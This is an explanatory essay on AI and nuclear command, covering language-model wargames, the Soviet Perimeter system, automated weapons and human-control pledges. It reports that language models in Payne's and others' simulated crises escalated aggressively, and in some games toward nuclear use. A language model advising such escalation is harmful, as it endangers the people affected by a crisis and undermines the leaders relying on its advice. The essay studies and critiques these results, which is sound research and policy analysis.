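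The rules also favored escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A strategic nuclear threat counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In most scenarios, players were told that backing down would bring disaster, and no player could win by keeping the peace. These rules make the complete absence of concessions less surprising, and it is weak evidence of what the same models would advise a president whose main aim was to avoid war.

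Payne's best reply is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about a threatened alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than hint at nuclear use. The rules therefore cannot have forced the other games to escalate as they did. But Payne accepts that 21 games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

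Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot show that machines are more ruthless than people. He cites a more direct comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave national security experts and language models the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much, but the models' responses could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected them. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports an earlier wargame in which all five models tested showed some form of escalation.

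Critics disagree about the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training texts are responsible. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record would get a distorted picture. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models show how models behave but provide little evidence about crises between human leaders.

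League and Dawson suspect that Payne's results stem from the design of the games. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the assigned goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to separate the two effects.

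If the models escalated because of the goal they were given, that would mean they have no general tendency to escalate, but not that they are safe advisers. Officials who consult an adviser in a crisis usually have a goal, and "settle this on our terms" is a natural one to give a model. Its advice could depend on whether an aide asked how to win the dispute or how to end it.

In *Shall we play a game?*, a short account of the study, Payne (2026) says that language models' behavior matters because the models are starting to support human strategists' decisions. Payne does not expect anyone to give the models control of nuclear weapons.

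ROMANCER, the crisis-planning simulation by Geist and colleagues, was inspired by a RAND model of the 1970s but focuses less on military operations and more on how leaders think, feel and deal with one another. Analysts can change an assumption and see whether a plan becomes more dangerous, which is harder with a language model whose assumptions come from billions of words of text. The results published with the prototype are only illustrative, so they do not show how well it would identify risks in a real crisis.

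## Automatic launch, the Soviet Perimeter system and human control

The last human decision before a nuclear launch is the order to fire. In the late 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer that would make this decision by itself. In the version he described in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), sensors all over the United States send signals to the computer. If it registers, for example, five nuclear explosions there, it sets off a device that destroys all human life.

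Such a machine would be an excellent deterrent in some respects, because an enemy would find it terrifying and could not hope that its owner would lose his nerve. But nobody could stop it once it had started, and one misjudgment or faulty sensor could kill everyone. Geist and Lohn note that Kahn meant it as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. Novelists and filmmakers took up the idea anyway, and Geist told KBIA that nuclear-armed computers run amok in so many films because they make for "a great story".

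### Dead Hand and Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer to automatic launch than any other state Geist and Lohn discuss. Late in the Cold War, its leaders believed the United States wanted to be able to win a nuclear war by striking first. They feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation.

Geist and Lohn base their account on *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would have launched the surviving missiles if it could not contact the political leadership after an attack. They seem to have rejected it in favor of Perimeter (Perimetr in Russian), which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field but always keep a human in the loop. Many other writers call Perimeter itself "Dead Hand", so a statement that Russia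 has a dead hand does not necessarily mean that its missiles can launch automatically.

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper of 2016, and Horowitz describe how Perimeter reportedly works:

1. Leaders switch the system on in a crisis. It is normally off.
2. Sensors look for a nuclear explosion by measuring light, radioactivity, ground shocks and air pressure.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership. In Horowitz's account, it alerts the General Staff, the central military command, and looks for a response.
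4. If there is no response, launch authority passes to people lower in the chain of command.

The accounts differ on what happens next. According to Barrett, an officer in a hardened bunker makes the final decision. Horowitz says most accounts suggest that authority passes to local commanders and that the system fires communication rockets to notify them of the launch order. In this second version, it is less clear at what point a person could refuse.

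Experts also disagree about how much of the system the Soviet Union built. Barrett reports that Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought it was only partly in place, while others thought deployment had gone further. An article in War on the Rocks says without qualification that Moscow deployed it. Some of the evidence comes from interviews with Soviet insiders, including two from 1990 and 1993 that Horowitz cites. Geist and Lohn hedge their account with "reportedly" and "it seems".

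### What the officer in the bunker would know

Even if a person makes the final decision, they may have little information. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off one nuclear weapon near Washington and another near Moscow. The Moscow explosion triggers Perimeter's sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, along with ordinary radio and television. The officer feels the blast but does not know about the explosion near Washington. His console shows that Russia is under nuclear attack, and he has an hour to decide whether to fire at the United States.

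Perimeter seems to require two separate signs of an attack, an explosion and a loss of contact, but a single bomb near Moscow could produce both, whoever set it off. A third country that attacked Russia would probably also strike Russian communications, and Barrett worries that an officer could mistake such an attack for an American one.

Barrett also considers asteroids. About eight a year explode somewhere in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the earth, one would explode within 100 kilometers of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. To mislead Perimeter, the explosion would also have to coincide with a crisis and a communications failure, so asteroids are a much smaller danger than a bomb.

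Perimeter could also make war less likely. Generals who were confident of retaliating even after their leaders had died would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Barrett suggests that the Soviet Union's own generals may have been the most important audience for Perimeter. That may explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, even though a doomsday machine cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it, as the title character of the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* points out. Barrett also cites Blair's argument that such a system could be less dangerous than a policy of launching on warning. The argument depends on the generals trusting Perimeter and on leaders keeping it off outside a crisis.

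Russian state media have repeatedly claimed that Perimeter still exists and uses AI. Geist and Lohn report these claims without endorsing them, and Horowitz writes that the Soviet system did not involve AI. Russia may have updated the system since, but the steps it reportedly follows require only sensors and a few fixed rules, and journalists often use "artificial intelligence" loosely.

### Why leaders kept the decision for themselves

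Geist and Lohn write that American and Soviet officials were otherwise unwilling to let computers make launch decisions because they were determined to keep that power for themselves and because automatic retaliation did not solve difficult problems such as compellence and crisis stability.

Compellence, unlike deterrence, means forcing an enemy to do something it does not want to do. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to remove missiles it had already sent to Cuba. A machine that retaliated for an attack on American cities would not have helped him. A machine set to attack unless the missiles left by a deadline would have pressured Moscow, but it could not have made the deal that helped end the crisis. As part of that deal, Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

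Automation might seem more useful for protecting allies, who may doubt that an American president would risk a nuclear war for them. Geist and Lohn quote the British defense minister Denis Healey, who said that it took only five percent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five percent to reassure the Europeans. The War on the Rocks article argues that automation can make nuclear threats more credible. A leader who cannot call off an attack cannot give in to pressure, much like Schelling's negotiator who throws away his hearing aid.

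However, programmers would have to define in advance what counts as an invasion. If they set the threshold low, a border skirmish could start a nuclear war, and if they set it high, an enemy could seize territory in small steps. Horowitz thinks some fears about AI and nuclear weapons may be exaggerated, partly because leaders don't want to commit themselves in advance.

Neither of Geist and Lohn's reasons matters much after a successful decapitation strike, because the leaders are dead and no longer have power to guard, and once nuclear weapons have destroyed the capital, little of the crisis is left to manage. This helps explain why the main exception to the pattern was a system for that situation.

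### Automating plans and weapons

Governments have been more willing to automate the work before and after the order to fire than the order itself. In the late 1980s, the United States' Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) explored using AI to plan attacks on Soviet mobile missile launchers. Geist and Lohn explain that it would have used expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. Crews in B-2 bombers would then have carried out the plans.

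SAPE kept people in control of the weapons, since an American crew had to drop every bomb, but it could still have been destabilizing. Geist and Lohn write that the wider set of systems it belonged to, if completed, would have severely threatened the survival of the Soviet arsenal. Soviet leaders who feared losing their missiles would have had more reason to fire early.

Russia's Status-6, now called Poseidon, automates the delivery of a very large nuclear warhead. It is a torpedo-shaped underwater drone powered by a nuclear reactor, and because radio signals travel poorly through seawater, it would have to find its own way past American defenses. Russian television showed a briefing slide about it in November 2015, which most Western observers took to be a deliberate leak. The slide listed a range of up to 10,000 kilometers and a top speed of 185 kilometers an hour, though Geist and Lohn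 thought it might travel at about 100.

A person could still order the weapon's launch, but it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometers at 100 kilometers an hour. Governments could agree to stop fighting in that time and then be unable to recall the weapon.

Geist and Lohn think Russia probably intended the Status-6 drone as a last resort for retaliation, but some Westerners saw it as a doomsday weapon. Geist and Lohn use this example to show how one country's secure retaliatory force can look like a threat to another. Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested the drone under nuclear power, but Horowitz (2026) still describes its existence and readiness as disputed.

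The United States has been more cautious about nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz quotes General Robin Rand, who said in 2016, when he led the Air Force's nuclear forces, that he liked "the man in the loop" for the new B-21 bomber. Horowitz also presents the case for uncrewed bombers and submarines, which could stay out for months and might make a small nuclear power more confident that it could retaliate. But he expects most countries to avoid such weapons if they think they would lose control of them.

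### Where Geist draws the line

Geist and Lohn called autonomous control of American launchers unlikely, which was a forecast rather than a proposal to ban it. Their clearest demand is that any AI with a role in decisions about going to war, escalating or launching should have to pass rigorous testing, including tests in which people try to fool it as an enemy would.

Some participants in their 2017 workshops wanted to keep strategic nuclear advice under strictly human control, and others called that unrealistic. They were arguing about software that advises leaders, and the paper does not mention anyone who favored automatic launch.

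Geist's comment in the World Economic Forum article about humans who are "still quote-unquote in control" points to a limit of rules about who gives the launch order. Requiring a person to give it would not stop a frightened leader from firing early.

Neither the 2018 paper nor Geist's remarks to the World Economic Forum and KBIA include an explicit rule that a person must authorize every nuclear launch, and Lin's review of his book does not mention one. Çise Karadeniz, reviewing the book in *Insight Turkey*, writes that it makes no specific policy recommendations for crisis management, arms control or international norms. She says it concentrates on blinding and misleading an enemy's version of WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, a strategy Geist calls "Anti-WOPR". Geist has observed that the military is not eager to replace human decision-makers, but this observation concerns officers' preferences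 and does not establish what he would permit or forbid.

### Official pledges

The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of American nuclear policy, promises to keep a person involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, describes the origins of the American pledge in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026). He proposed a pledge in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended restrictions. He recalls that Defense Department staff found the idea strange because they could not see why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions.

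Because the pledge includes the word "informing", it could cover warning and advice, the steps that worry Geist most. But a government could claim to meet the pledge by having an officer pass along a computer's assessment without checking it.

Congress adopted a narrower principle in December 2024. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but it does not ban any particular system. A 2023 bill to bar federal spending on launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control did not pass.

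In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that this was much simpler and narrower than the American pledge. He would not call it an agreement and said only that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting. But Shanahan and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* call it an agreement.

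People who support human control also differ on how much of a nuclear war it should cover. Shanahan holds that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. McGuire insists on a human decision to use the first nuclear weapon, but he expects that AI might make many later decisions, possibly including further nuclear use. For now, he would still rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons, because he thinks they may offer too little military advantage to justify the risk. Vaddi describes a future in which the president approves a general plan, but not each strike, and autonomous weapons already in the region carry out the plan.

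A speaker on Lawfare had interviewed several former heads of Strategic Command, and all were adamant about keeping a human in the loop. He said this was not really the issue, because AI was spreading through the rest of the nuclear architecture.

These pledges are hard to verify. Vaddi notes that militaries keep their uses of AI secret. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops had already doubted that governments could apply rules like those against nuclear proliferation to military AI. Some suggested monitoring the sensors these systems need, or controlling the supply of advanced chips, which come from a few factories. Most participants in the third workshop were skeptical of arms control for AI, and many thought it would be impossible or would require unacceptable measures such as interning researchers. An inspector might be able to confirm that an officer sits at a launch console, but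 not how closely the officer would question the information on the screen.

### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019, the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for more automation. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they warned that Russian and Chinese modernization was shrinking the time American leaders would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send orders. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI could leave the existing command system too slow for the president to make a considered decision. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system with responses that leaders have chosen in advance.

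Lowther and McGiffin are right that some attacks might leave the president only a few minutes to respond. But a system that had to respond that quickly would depend on warning data. If the Soviet Union had connected its missiles to such a system in 1983, a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could have started a nuclear war, because no officer like Petrov could have intervened. Perimeter reportedly avoids this danger by waiting for nuclear explosions on the ground.

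An American system could also wait for explosions, but it would then lose most of its speed advantage. It could not save missiles in their silos, and submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later without it. ChinaTalk, in its summary of the conversation with Vaddi and McGuire, states that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. The argument for an American dead hand is stronger if an attack could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation, the fear that led Soviet leaders to build Perimeter.
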